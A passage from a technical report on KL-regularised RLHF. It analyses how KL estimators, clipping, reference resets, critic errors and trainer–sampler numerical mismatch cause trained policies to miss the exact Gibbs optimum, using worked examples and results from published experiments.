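with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier on π_ref is now β/(λ − r), where the Gibbs policy has exp(r/β)/Z.

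In the three-response example, at β = 0.5, the k3 solution has λ of about 2.035 and gives the policy (0.172, 0.121, 0.707), while the Gibbs policy is (0.133, 0.350, 0.517). The k3 solution gives more probability to the best response than the Gibbs policy does, but it makes the worst response more likely than the middle one. Its expected reward is 1.535 and its divergence from the reference is 1.545 nats, so J_β is 0.763. This is 0.069 below the Gibbs policy's value, even after full convergence. The gap was 0.108 for the imperfect policy, which had stopped early.

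The calculation above is exact for responses that consist of a single choice, but real implementations apply k3 separately to each token of a longer response. Shah and colleagues show that the expected gradient is then a sum of per-token forward-KL gradients, evaluated on prefixes sampled from the policy. The forward KL between complete responses would instead use prefixes sampled from the reference. The per-token gradient also omits each token's effect on later prefixes, so in general it may not be the gradient of any objective.

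The same issue affects k2. Liu and colleagues prove their result for a whole response treated as one action, where k2 is half the square of the summed log-ratio. If code instead squares each token's log-ratio and adds the squares, the gradient weights each token only by its own log-ratio. The correct gradient also includes the divergence that the token leads to later. PPO with k1 in the reward includes those later penalties, as long as the discount factor is 1 and the critic is accurate.

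Putting the KL penalty in the reward also differs from adding it as a separate loss when PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO's importance ratio multiplies it along with the rest of the reward. Liu and colleagues note that code with a separate KL loss usually omits this correction, so its gradient is biased after the first step on each batch, even for k2.

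### What happened in experiments

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open maths model, with GRPO on about 7,300 problems. They set β to 0.5 and took a single gradient step on each batch of 256 responses, so the samples always came from the current policy. With k1 as a loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run with no penalty. The k2 loss kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and its rewards and response lengths varied less. These results match the derivation, but they come from one small model. Also, because GRPO rescales rewards, neither the k2 nor the k3 run was maximising J_β at the stated β.

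Shah and colleagues avoided that rescaling by using RLOO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward and with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They found:

| Penalty | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 as a loss | Unstable for some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
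| k3 as a loss | Stable |

With k1 as a loss, Llama was stable only at β = 0.1. Qwen was unstable at β = 1, and the paper's text and one of its captions give conflicting results for β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues had seen no instability with k1 as a loss. Because the term contributes only noise, either outcome can occur, depending on how much noise it takes to destabilise a particular run.

Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward produced more accurate models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 as a loss was as follows:

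| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative improvements, not percentage points. In a shorter experiment at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also put k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, so the advantage does not depend on using k1.

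None of this measures J_β. A larger β lowered accuracy in the mathematics experiments, and Qwen3-4B did best with no penalty in a separate test on predicting program inputs and outputs. The same β restrains the policy by different amounts in the two forms, as the three-response example shows. Part of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than the error in its gradient.

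Shah and colleagues measured the trained policies to look for an explanation of the difference in accuracy, but they say the measurements do not explain it. The forward KL was lower with k3 as a loss, as the derivation predicts. Entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, was lower with k1 in the reward. This appears to conflict with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found slightly higher entropy with k2 than with k3, because k2 as a loss and k1 in the reward should be equivalent on fresh samples. However, the two papers used different models, algorithms and values of β.

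The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where an older copy of the policy generates responses while the current one is being updated. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with β = 0.005. Training became unstable without a penalty but stayed stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. None of the four placements has an unbiased gradient in this setting.

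### Clipping the log-ratio

To reduce noise, some implementations also clip the log-ratio ℓ to [−τ, τ], because a rare response can have a log-ratio large enough to dominate a batch. This is separate from PPO's clipping, which acts on the ratio to π_old.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study what clipping costs. They compare the value of the clipped objective on a finite sample with the value of the true one, which uses the true reward and an unclipped penalty. The difference is at most the sum of three errors:

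1. Sampling error, because there are finitely many prompts and responses.
2. Reward shift error, because the reward model is less accurate on the trained policy's responses than on its own training data.
3. Clipping error, β times the difference between the average log-ratio with and without clipping.

For a fixed policy, n prompts and K responses to each, and rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is with 95% probability at most

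(1 + 2βτ) · [√(log 80 / (2n)) + √(log 80 / (2nK))].

The first factor in the bound is the width of the range allowed for the clipped, penalised reward. With β = 0.1, 10,000 prompts and four responses per prompt, the bound is 0.067 for τ = 10 and 0.244 for τ = 50, so tighter clipping gives a better guarantee. Extra responses to the same prompts reduce only the second square root, because they provide no information about other prompts.

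The clipping error does not depend on n or K, so a larger sample makes the estimate of the clipped objective more precise but does not bring that objective closer to J_β. In the three-response example with τ = 2, the policy that always gives the third response has a log-ratio of about 3, which clipping reduces to 2. This raises the policy's value from 0.502 to 1.000, while the Gibbs policy's value rises only from 0.832 to 0.919. An exact solver with unlimited samples would therefore rank the policy that always gives the third response above the Gibbs policy, even though its true J_β is 0.330 lower.

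Once a response's log-ratio exceeds the threshold τ, making the response more likely does not increase its penalty. More data reduces the sampling error but not the clipping error, so a larger dataset justifies a higher threshold.

### Dropping the penalty

Some developers deliberately change the objective, most simply by setting β to zero. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They chose β = 0 for the final recipe.

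Lambert attributes the shift to tool-using agents, which produce long trajectories, often from a slightly outdated copy of the policy or through different inference software. The more damaging drift in these runs is away from the policy that generated the samples, and a penalty on distance from π_ref is poorly suited to limiting it. TMax runs had no instabilities when trajectories stayed below five assistant turns, and instabilities increased beyond ten.

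Without the penalty, the optimum usually isn't unique. If an automatic check gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, any policy that is always correct is optimal, however little it resembles the reference policy. The solver is easier to assess in one respect, because the expected reward cannot exceed 1 and the optimality gap is therefore at most the policy's failure rate, which can be measured.

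The path training takes determines which of the many optima it approaches. Stopping mirror descent early has the same effect as raising β, even when β starts at zero. In that case, after t steps of size η from π_ref, the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(tηr), which is the Gibbs policy for a penalty weight of 1/(tη). PPO only approximates mirror descent, but Lambert describes similar behaviour in real models, where reinforcement learning tends to find high-reward policies that stay close to the starting point even without an explicit penalty.

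### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Zhang and Zhang's formula for the combined effect of several exact rounds is short to derive. Starting from π_0, the first round at weight β gives π_1 ∝ π_0 · exp(r/β). The second uses π_1 as its reference and gives

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp(r/β) ∝ π_0 · exp(2r/β).

The normalising constants don't depend on the response, so they drop out. After T rounds,

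π_T ∝ π_0 · exp(Tr/β) = π_0 · exp(r/(β/T)),

which is the Gibbs policy for the original reference and a weight of β/T. The penalty in every round is still β, but the total restraint on distance from π_0 weakens each time. In the three-response example, two exact rounds at β = 0.5 give (0.004, 0.084, 0.912), the exact solution for β = 0.25.

Errors also build up differently when each round's policy becomes the next reference. If the policy after round t has an error of e_t(y) in the log-probability of y, that error carries over, and after T rounds the log-probability contains the sum of all T errors, apart from normalisation. With a fixed reference, each mirror-descent step multiplies earlier errors by 1 − α, because the step also moves the policy towards the original target. In Zhang and Zhang's guarantee for the final policy, the contribution of imperfect fitting grows with the square of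 the number of rounds.

Resetting the reference policy during training improved accuracy in an ablation of Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization, an alternative to policy-gradient training. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained for 8,000 updates at β = 0.01 and tested on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 32.96% with a fixed reference and 46.58% when the reference was reset every 160 updates. The second figure is an average over three random seeds and the first comes from a single seed, but the difference of 13.6 points is far larger than the standard deviation between seeds, which was 0.16.

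The change in effective β can hardly explain the result. By the composition formula, 50 rounds lower it from 0.01 to 0.0002, so the target puts more weight on correct answers. But with rewards of 0 and 1, one exact round at β = 0.01 already multiplies the odds of a correct response by e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. The Gibbs policy for the fixed reference would therefore answer correctly almost every time on any training problem that the base model had a realistic chance of solving. The two targets have almost the same expected reward on such problems, so the difference must come from how closely training approached them or how well the results carried over to new problems. GRPO kept its initial reference in the same experiments and scored 42.64%, so a fixed reference does not in itself limit accuracy to 33%.

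Other researchers also report that resets help. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a method for long training runs that uses k2 as a loss and periodically resets the reference. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

### Telling a wrong objective from an unfinished run

Let F be the objective that the code actually maximises, π_F its maximiser and π̂ the policy that training returns. The optimality gap on J_β is then

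J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = [J_β(π*) − J_β(π_F)] + [J_β(π_F) − J_β(π̂)].

The first bracket is the cost of the change of objective, and better optimisation cannot reduce it. The second bracket depends on the solver. It can be negative, because a run heading for the wrong optimum may pass close to π* on the way, and in that case training for longer makes J_β worse. For the three-response example at β = 0.5, the first bracket is:

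| Penalty | Policy at convergence | KL from π_ref (nats) | Gap on J_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | (0.133, 0.350, 0.517) | 1.106 | 0 |
| k3 as a loss | (0.172, 0.121, 0.707) | 1.545 | 0.069 |
| Two rounds with a reset reference | (0.004, 0.084, 0.912) | 2.535 | 0.191 |
| None, or k1 as a loss | (0, 0, 1) | 2.996 | 0.330 |

Whether these gaps count as errors depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who resets the reference has chosen to move further from π_0, so a gap measured with the original reference and β is irrelevant. A developer who sets β = 0.5 and selects k3 as a loss may believe that training will reach the Gibbs policy. Even with a perfect optimiser, a theorem about J_β applies to that run only if its ε_opt is at least 0.069. The estimator is often a configuration option, so two runs described as using the same β can have different optima.

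A developer can look for this mismatch without knowing Z by checking whether the penalised rewards r − βℓ are equal across responses, as they are at π*. For the converged k3 policy they are 0.702, 1.364 and 0.675, so the middle response is too rare even though the gradient of the training loss is zero. The check covers only responses that the policy still samples, so a policy that always gives the third response passes it despite a gap of 0.330.

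## Errors in the policy updates

Even when the code computes the KL penalty correctly, a PPO update does not follow the gradient of J_β exactly. PPO estimates the gradient from a limited batch of responses, weights each token by an advantage estimated with a critic, and takes several steps on text that the current policy did not generate. All three introduce errors, and only some of them shrink with more data.

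### Noise and bias

An estimated gradient is the true gradient plus noise and bias. Noise varies from batch to batch and averages to zero, so its typical size falls as 1/√N with N independent responses. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many batches.

In the three-response example, the imperfect policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) has a true gradient of (−0.020, −0.097, 0.117), with a length of 0.153. An estimate from one sampled response has a root-mean-square error of 0.230, which is larger than the gradient. With 100 responses, the error falls to 0.023. If a faulty critic understates the third response's advantage by 1, the average estimate becomes (0.020, 0.023, −0.043), and an update in that direction makes the best response less likely. A larger batch reduces the noise in the estimate but doesn't correct the critic's error.

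The best-known measurements of gradient quality come from simulated robots, not language models. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary PPO and TRPO gradient estimates, based on about 2,000 actions, with a near-exact gradient based on millions. The two directions were only weakly related, and sometimes unrelated or opposed. The match was worse on harder tasks and later in training, yet the robots kept improving. A poor estimate can still improve the policy if, on average, it points slightly towards higher reward.

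### Reused samples and clipping

PPO's first step on a batch uses fresh data. Suppose that a few steps later the policy has moved from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.20, 0.55, 0.25). The third response's importance ratio is now 1.25, beyond the usual limit of 1.2, so its term no longer contributes to the gradient. At this point the exact gradients, with no sampling noise, are:

| Gradient | First response | Second response | Third response |
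|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient of J_β | −0.026 | −0.083 | 0.110 |
| Surrogate without clipping | −0.027 | −0.110 | 0.137 |
| Surrogate with clipping | 0.002 | −0.029 | 0.027 |

Without clipping, the surrogate overstates the benefit of making the third response more likely, because its advantages and KL penalties are those of the old policy. With clipping, the entry for the third response is a quarter of its true value, and the entry for the first has the wrong sign. The third response still becomes more likely, because lowering the second response's probability frees probability for the other two. Longer responses add another error because the prefixes also come from the old policy.

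Ilyas and colleagues looked for this bias by plotting the surrogate and the true reward around the current policy. The two roughly agreed early in training, but later, steps that raised PPO's surrogate often lowered the true reward. Using several orders of magnitude more samples largely fixed this mismatch for TRPO but not for PPO, so noise cannot fully explain it.

Clipping may also matter less than the rest of the code. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, listed nine features of a standard PPO implementation that the original paper left out or barely mentioned, such as scaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate of average reward:

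| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extra features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with extra features but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without the extra features | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

Adding the features generally changed the reward more than switching between PPO and TRPO did. PPO without clipping matched or nearly matched standard PPO on two tasks but did clearly worse on Walker2d, even though Engstrom and colleagues had searched for the combination of features that worked best without clipping. In the clipped runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit.

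In RLHF, scaling the reward but not the KL penalty would also change the objective, as it does in GRPO.

In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) replaced clipping with a smooth penalty whose gradient fades to zero as a token's log-ratio reaches a margin. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the KL-regularised objective with three random seeds per method. Under PPO, the average final reward score rose from 0.195 with clipping to 0.500 with the smooth penalty, but under GRPO it fell slightly, from 0.488 to 0.457. The smooth penalty did not consistently reduce how far GRPO moved from the policy that generated each batch. The new loss also uses only the sign of each advantage, so the PPO result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. The reward scores do not subtract the KL penalty, so they cannot show which method came closer to the Gibbs policy.

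### How critic errors become bias

Ilyas and colleagues found that critics fitted their training targets well but differed from the true expected returns by about 50%. With λ below 1, the target includes the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match it without being accurate. Agents trained with these inaccurate critics still ended with almost ten times the reward of agents trained without a baseline.

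Whether a critic's error causes noise or bias depends on where it enters the advantage. Let e_t be the critic's prediction at state s_t minus the true expected return. With no discounting, the critic's errors change the advantage estimate by

−e_t + (1 − λ)(e_{t+1} + λe_{t+2} + λ²e_{t+3} + …).

The first term is the same whichever token the policy chooses next, so it adds noise but no bias. The other terms depend on that choice. At λ = 1 they are zero, and at λ = 0.95 they add up to a weighted average of the critic's errors, mostly over the next few dozen tokens.

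In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied a severe case of this bias. When they applied standard PPO to a model that writes long chains of reasoning before answering, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, as is common and as InstructGPT did. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores, which inflated the advantages of early tokens.

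Yuan and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to this inflation, but inflation that is equal for every possible next token would average out. The formula suggests a more specific mechanism. Suppose the critic is 0.5 too low on every unfinished response. If the response ends now, no further predictions enter the advantage. If it continues for another 100 tokens, the errors in the later predictions lower the advantage by 0.497, so stopping looks about half a point better than it is.

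With λ = 0.95, the final reward also fades from the critic's training target, where its weight is only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end. The critic must therefore learn its predictions for early tokens mostly from its predictions for later ones, and information about the outcome moves back only about 20 tokens each time the critic is refitted. It would take roughly 400 refits to reach the start of an 8,000-token response.

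Their repair, VC-PPO, has two parts. Before training the policy, they freeze it and train the critic on its responses, using the final reward as the target. During training they keep λ = 1 for the critic but let the policy use a lower value. They tested this on Qwen2.5-32B with competition mathematics, a reward of 1 or −1 and no KL penalty. With contexts of 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, was:

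| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% |

The paper's introduction reports an improvement from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the higher score comes from contexts of 16,000 tokens, where GRPO scored 38.9%. The third row is also hard to interpret. Three of its four test scores match those of a run that used λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic, so it probably shows the harm from a noisier policy gradient rather than from a biased critic target.

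In one comparison that fixed the critic's λ at 1, accuracy was 34.3% with a policy λ of 0.9, 41.3% with 0.95, 41.9% with 0.99 and 29.4% with 1. The unbiased setting, λ = 1, did worst, which suggests that some bias can be worth accepting to reduce noise.

### Testing the critic one change at a time

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) designed a test in which any failure must come from the optimiser. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% reward. Each iteration used 1,024 responses for four gradient steps, and each run lasted 1,500 iterations.

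In experiments by Qi and colleagues, standard PPO collapsed after an initial rise, even at λ = 1. Critic errors cause no bias at that setting, so critic bias could not explain the collapse. Training became stable when they replaced PPO's limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a token's probability could rise from 0.001 to 0.101 on one batch, whereas PPO's usual clipping stops encouraging increases beyond 0.0012.

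They then set λ to 0.99, which made training unstable again, and changed the critic in steps:

- **Bounded predictions.** The original critic predicted returns outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting its output to that range stabilised training.
- **Final reward as the critic's target.** This improved stability further. With the old target, the critic had seemed to explain nearly all the variation in returns while the policy's training was failing.
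- **No advantage normalisation.** Advantages should shrink as a policy approaches its optimum. Dividing them by their standard deviation prevents this, so if the standard deviation falls to 0.01, normalisation multiplies the remaining noise by 100.
- **A λ that depends on length.** They used λ = 1 − 1/(0.4L) for a response of L tokens, or 0.9975 for 1,000 tokens and 0.99975 for 10,000. The final error then has a weight of about 8% at the first token, whatever the length.

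Giving the critic the reference answer, which the policy never saw, sped up training but made accuracy on new problems peak earlier.

In larger tests, including one with 40,300 problems and two with 30-billion-parameter models, the full recipe beat a strong critic-based baseline. With one response per prompt, it also matched or beat a relative of GRPO that sampled 16 per prompt, when both used the same total number of responses. That comparison excludes the resources needed to train the critic. The results cover mathematics and rubric-based grading, and the bounded critic requires a known reward range. Adding a KL penalty means the return no longer has a known range, because the log-ratios in the penalty have no fixed bounds.

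### Why one model has two sets of probabilities

The importance ratio can only correct for the policy that generated the responses. In most large systems, a fast inference engine (the sampler) generates the responses and separate software (the trainer) computes the gradients. Zhang gives two reasons why their policies differ. In asynchronous training, the sampler keeps using old weights while the trainer updates its own, because an agent's task can take minutes. Even with identical weights, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities.

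Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Inference engines use different low-level code from trainers, often with lower numerical precision, and even the batch size can change the order of operations. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch particularly severe in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks.

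Small differences between the trainer's and sampler's token probabilities accumulate over a response. Suppose the log-ratio of the two probabilities varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the total is 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, so the probability of the whole response is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Over 16,000 tokens, the factor is about 3.5.

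Weighting each response by its full ratio would remove the bias, but a few responses would then dominate the average. The effective sample size measures this as the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the share of the batch that remains is:

| Standard deviation per token | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
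| 0.01 | 90% | 20% |
| 0.03 | 41% | Less than one in a million |

PPO reduces noise in its policy updates by using a separate probability ratio for each token instead of multiplying the ratios across the whole response. This leaves bias because the prefixes and continuations still come from the older policy that generated the samples. Truncating large ratios reduces the noise further but adds more bias.

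### How much damage the mismatch does

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of numerical mismatch with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The first experiments used REINFORCE with one gradient step per batch, so neither clipping nor reused data could explain the results. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary inference engine, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the AIME score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

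In GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With the ordinary engine, the outcome depended on which program supplied the old probabilities for the importance ratio:

- When the trainer recomputed them, the ratio left out the numerical mismatch entirely. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later collapsed to almost zero. The usual KL estimates stayed nearly flat during the first decline.
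- When the sampler supplied them, the reward fell to about 0.4. The ratio now had the right denominator, but the gradient still improved the trainer's version of the policy and not the sampler's. In a separate check on the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

Mismatch between the trainer and the sampler also creates an update where there should be none. If every possible next token has the same advantage, the true policy gradient is zero. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the sampler gives them (0.6, 0.4). With an advantage of 1 for both, the average update to their logits is (0.1, −0.1), which pulls the trainer towards the sampler. With an advantage of −1, the update pushes the trainer away. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement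 Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this term drift and removes it by subtracting from ∇log π its average under the sampler at each prefix.

### Corrections for old weights and numerical differences

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources by computing a third probability, using the trainer's software with the sampler's weights. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, three times per setting. One sampler used low-precision numbers, while another never updated its weights during the run. Test accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with matched sampling:

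| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Ratios and centering together | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each error develops. The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, so it biased every update by a similar amount. The error from old weights compounds, because a biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next update more biased. In runs with a larger model, importance ratios no longer kept training on course from step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half. Li and colleagues recommend copying the current weights to the sampler at that point.

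Whether PPO fails when the sampler's weights are old depends on the implementation. In these runs, clipping measured movement from the trainer's policy just before each batch, which ignores the age of the sampler's weights. Marek and Ryabinin's PPO runs did not fail with old weights. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) reports that centering can also perform worse as the sampler's weights get older. Even with centering, the old policy still determines the prefixes and continuations.

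*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the numerical mismatch grows out of noisy gradients and changes in the model, and is not a fixed artefact. It reports that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly lengthen suppresses the mismatch. Li and colleagues measured only 40 steps and deliberately avoided runs that had collapsed, so the mismatch could be stable early on and grow later.

In the VeXact experiments, a post-hoc correction that truncated token ratios and discarded responses with a large total mismatch came close to the exact engine's results. But the right thresholds are hard to choose without a run on the exact engine for comparison, and discarding responses loses information.

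### What reduces each error

| Error | More samples | Smaller steps | Better numerical agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes | Yes, by averaging over more batches | No |
| Critic error when λ is below 1 | Only if they make the critic more accurate | Only by giving the critic time to catch up | No |
| Outdated advantages and prefixes in a reused batch | No | Yes | No |
| Clipping bias | No | Yes | No |
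| Amplified noise from normalising advantages | Partly | Partly | No |
| Old weights in the sampler | No | Yes, as do more frequent weight updates | No |
| Numerical mismatch | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Wrong gradient for the KL penalty | No | No | No |

Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed to move the policy the same distance, so a developer who takes smaller steps to reduce bias may exhaust a fixed budget before training is finished.

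## How close trained policies come to the exact solution

A training curve can show J_β but not its maximum, β log Z, so a run that levels off at 0.724 may have reached its optimum or may still be 0.108 below it, as in the three-response example.

Policies with nearly equal rewards can also differ greatly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* trains DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on one prompt with completions of at most two tokens, short enough that the total probability of swear words can be calculated directly. PPO, RLOO and the paper's own method reached almost the same average reward. However, the probability of swearing became much lower under the paper's method, which deliberately samples bad outputs, than under PPO and RLOO, where it fell quickly and then nearly stopped falling. These runs had no KL penalty, so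 they do not measure a gap in J_β, but they show that a rare kind of response has little effect on average reward.

The gap equals β log Z − J_β, so measuring it requires an estimate of log Z. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also uses this identity as the first step of its main proof.

### Rewards of 0 and 1

Averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy gives an estimate of Z and therefore of the best value, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out. If a correct response earns 1 and any other earns 0, the only unknown is the reference policy's success rate p:

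β log Z = β log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

Suppose p = 0.3 on some prompt and β = 0.1. The best possible value is then 0.880. A trained policy that succeeds 90% of the time at a divergence of 1.5 nats gets 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.75, so its gap is 0.130.

The estimate fails when successes are rare and β is small. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.01, the best value is 0.931, but 64 samples from the reference have a 94% chance of containing no correct response, which makes the estimate zero. The estimate also fails with learned rewards whenever a few rare responses contribute most of Z.

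### Bounding log Z from both sides

Samples can come from any policy q that covers the possible responses. Give each sampled response the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / q(y),

and let W be the average weight of K samples. W equals Z on average, whatever q is. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log W is at most log Z, so it is a lower bound. Treating this bound as log Z itself makes the gap look too small. In the three-response example, four samples from the reference give an average β log W of 0.597. The imperfect policy (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) already attains 0.724, so its estimated gap would be negative.

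An upper bound on log Z requires one exact sample from the Gibbs policy π*, placed at a random position among K − 1 samples from q. Because π*(y) = q(y)·w(y)/Z, this procedure multiplies the probability of any set of samples by W/Z compared with drawing all K from q. The average of log W under this procedure, minus log Z, is therefore a KL divergence between the two procedures. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the average is an upper bound on log Z.

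For the three-response example at β = 0.5, where the true value of β log Z is 0.832, the bounds are:

| Policy that supplies the samples | K | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0.350 | 1.385 |
| Reference | 4 | 0.597 | 1.064 |
| Imperfect policy | 1 | 0.724 | 0.956 |
| Imperfect policy | 4 | 0.794 | 0.870 |

More samples tighten both bounds, and so does a q that is closer to π*.

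### The twisted Monte Carlo measurements

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used bounds of this kind to estimate how far PPO ends from its target. (This is not the Zhao of *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*.) Their method builds responses one token at a time:

1. A learned "twist" function estimates, for any unfinished response, the average of exp(r/β) over its possible continuations.
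2. The sampler extends K unfinished responses by one token each, favouring tokens with a high twist value.
3. It weights the results, copies those with high weights and drops those with low ones.
4. Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of Z.

The estimate of Z is correct on average even if the twists are poor, but poor twists widen the gap between the bounds. For the upper bound, one of the K responses is an exact sample from π*, and the sampler keeps it through every round of copying. When Zhao and colleagues evaluated PPO, the bounds were about equally tight without the copying step, so they used the twists only to choose tokens, with K = 500.

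Each of the three tasks had a target of the form π_ref times a probability. In this report's notation, the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1.

- **Stories.** A model trained on simple children's stories writes 20 tokens, and the reward is the log-probability that a classifier judges them toxic.
- **Sentiment.** GPT-2 Medium writes the first 10 tokens of a product review, and the reward is the log-probability of a one-star rating.
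- **Infilling.** The story model writes 15 tokens to fit between a fixed opening and 10 given tokens. The reward is the log-probability of those 10 tokens under the original model.

Rejection sampling supplied exact samples for the first two tasks, although collecting 2,000 of them for the stories took several hours. Exact samples for infilling are faster to obtain. If the original model generates 25 tokens and the last 10 are treated as given, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target distribution for that ending.

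The table lists KL(π‖π*) and then KL(π*‖π), both in nats. Distributional policy gradient trains a policy on weighted or exact samples from the target, so it reduces KL(π*‖π) rather than KL(π‖π*).

| Method | Stories | Sentiment | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| Twists learned by a contrastive method | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
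| Three other ways of learning twists | 1.52–3.24 / 1.42–2.00 | 0.73–1.01 / 0.59–0.81 | 20.34–60.93 / 7.43–19.85 |

PPO came closest to the target on the stories, measured by the divergence it is trained to reduce. On sentiment it had the highest average of the six methods, but its five runs varied so much that the 95% interval is ±0.31. Distributional policy gradient had an advantage on infilling because it could train on exact samples, while PPO learned only from its own. PPO's second divergence was nearly three times as large there, which suggests that its policy rarely produced many of the responses that are likely under the target. Even when the task was reduced to generating two tokens before one given token, PPO's divergences were 0.52 and 1.09, compared with 0.16 and 0.14 for distributional policy gradient.

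Since β is 1, KL(π‖π*) is also the gap in J_β. The rewards are log-probabilities, so a gap in nats can be converted to a factor in probability. PPO's gap of 0.98 nats on the stories lowers J_β as much as making every response 2.7 times less likely to count as toxic, with no change in divergence. The gap of 19.37 nats on infilling converts to a factor of about 260 million. Infilling gaps can be this large because a badly chosen filling can make the 10 tokens after it almost impossible, so the rewards cover an enormous range.

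These gaps can't simply be rescaled to the values of β common in RLHF. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 0.98 nats would be a gap of only 0.049. But a smaller β also makes the target more concentrated, and PPO might end up many more nats away from it. When Zhao and colleagues tried more concentrated targets, they had no exact samples and so no upper bound.

Several features of the set-up make the results hard to apply to current training. The story model has 33 million parameters. For sentiment, PPO trained only a small network on top of a frozen GPT-2 Medium, so some of the gap may be approximation error. The learning rates came from a coarse search, and nobody tuned the number of PPO gradient steps per batch, which was four. On the first two tasks, PPO trained on about 205,000 responses to a single prompt, far more per prompt than an RLHF run provides. The measurements show that PPO could stop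 a substantial distance from a known target on small problems in 2024, but they do not give a typical value of ε_opt.

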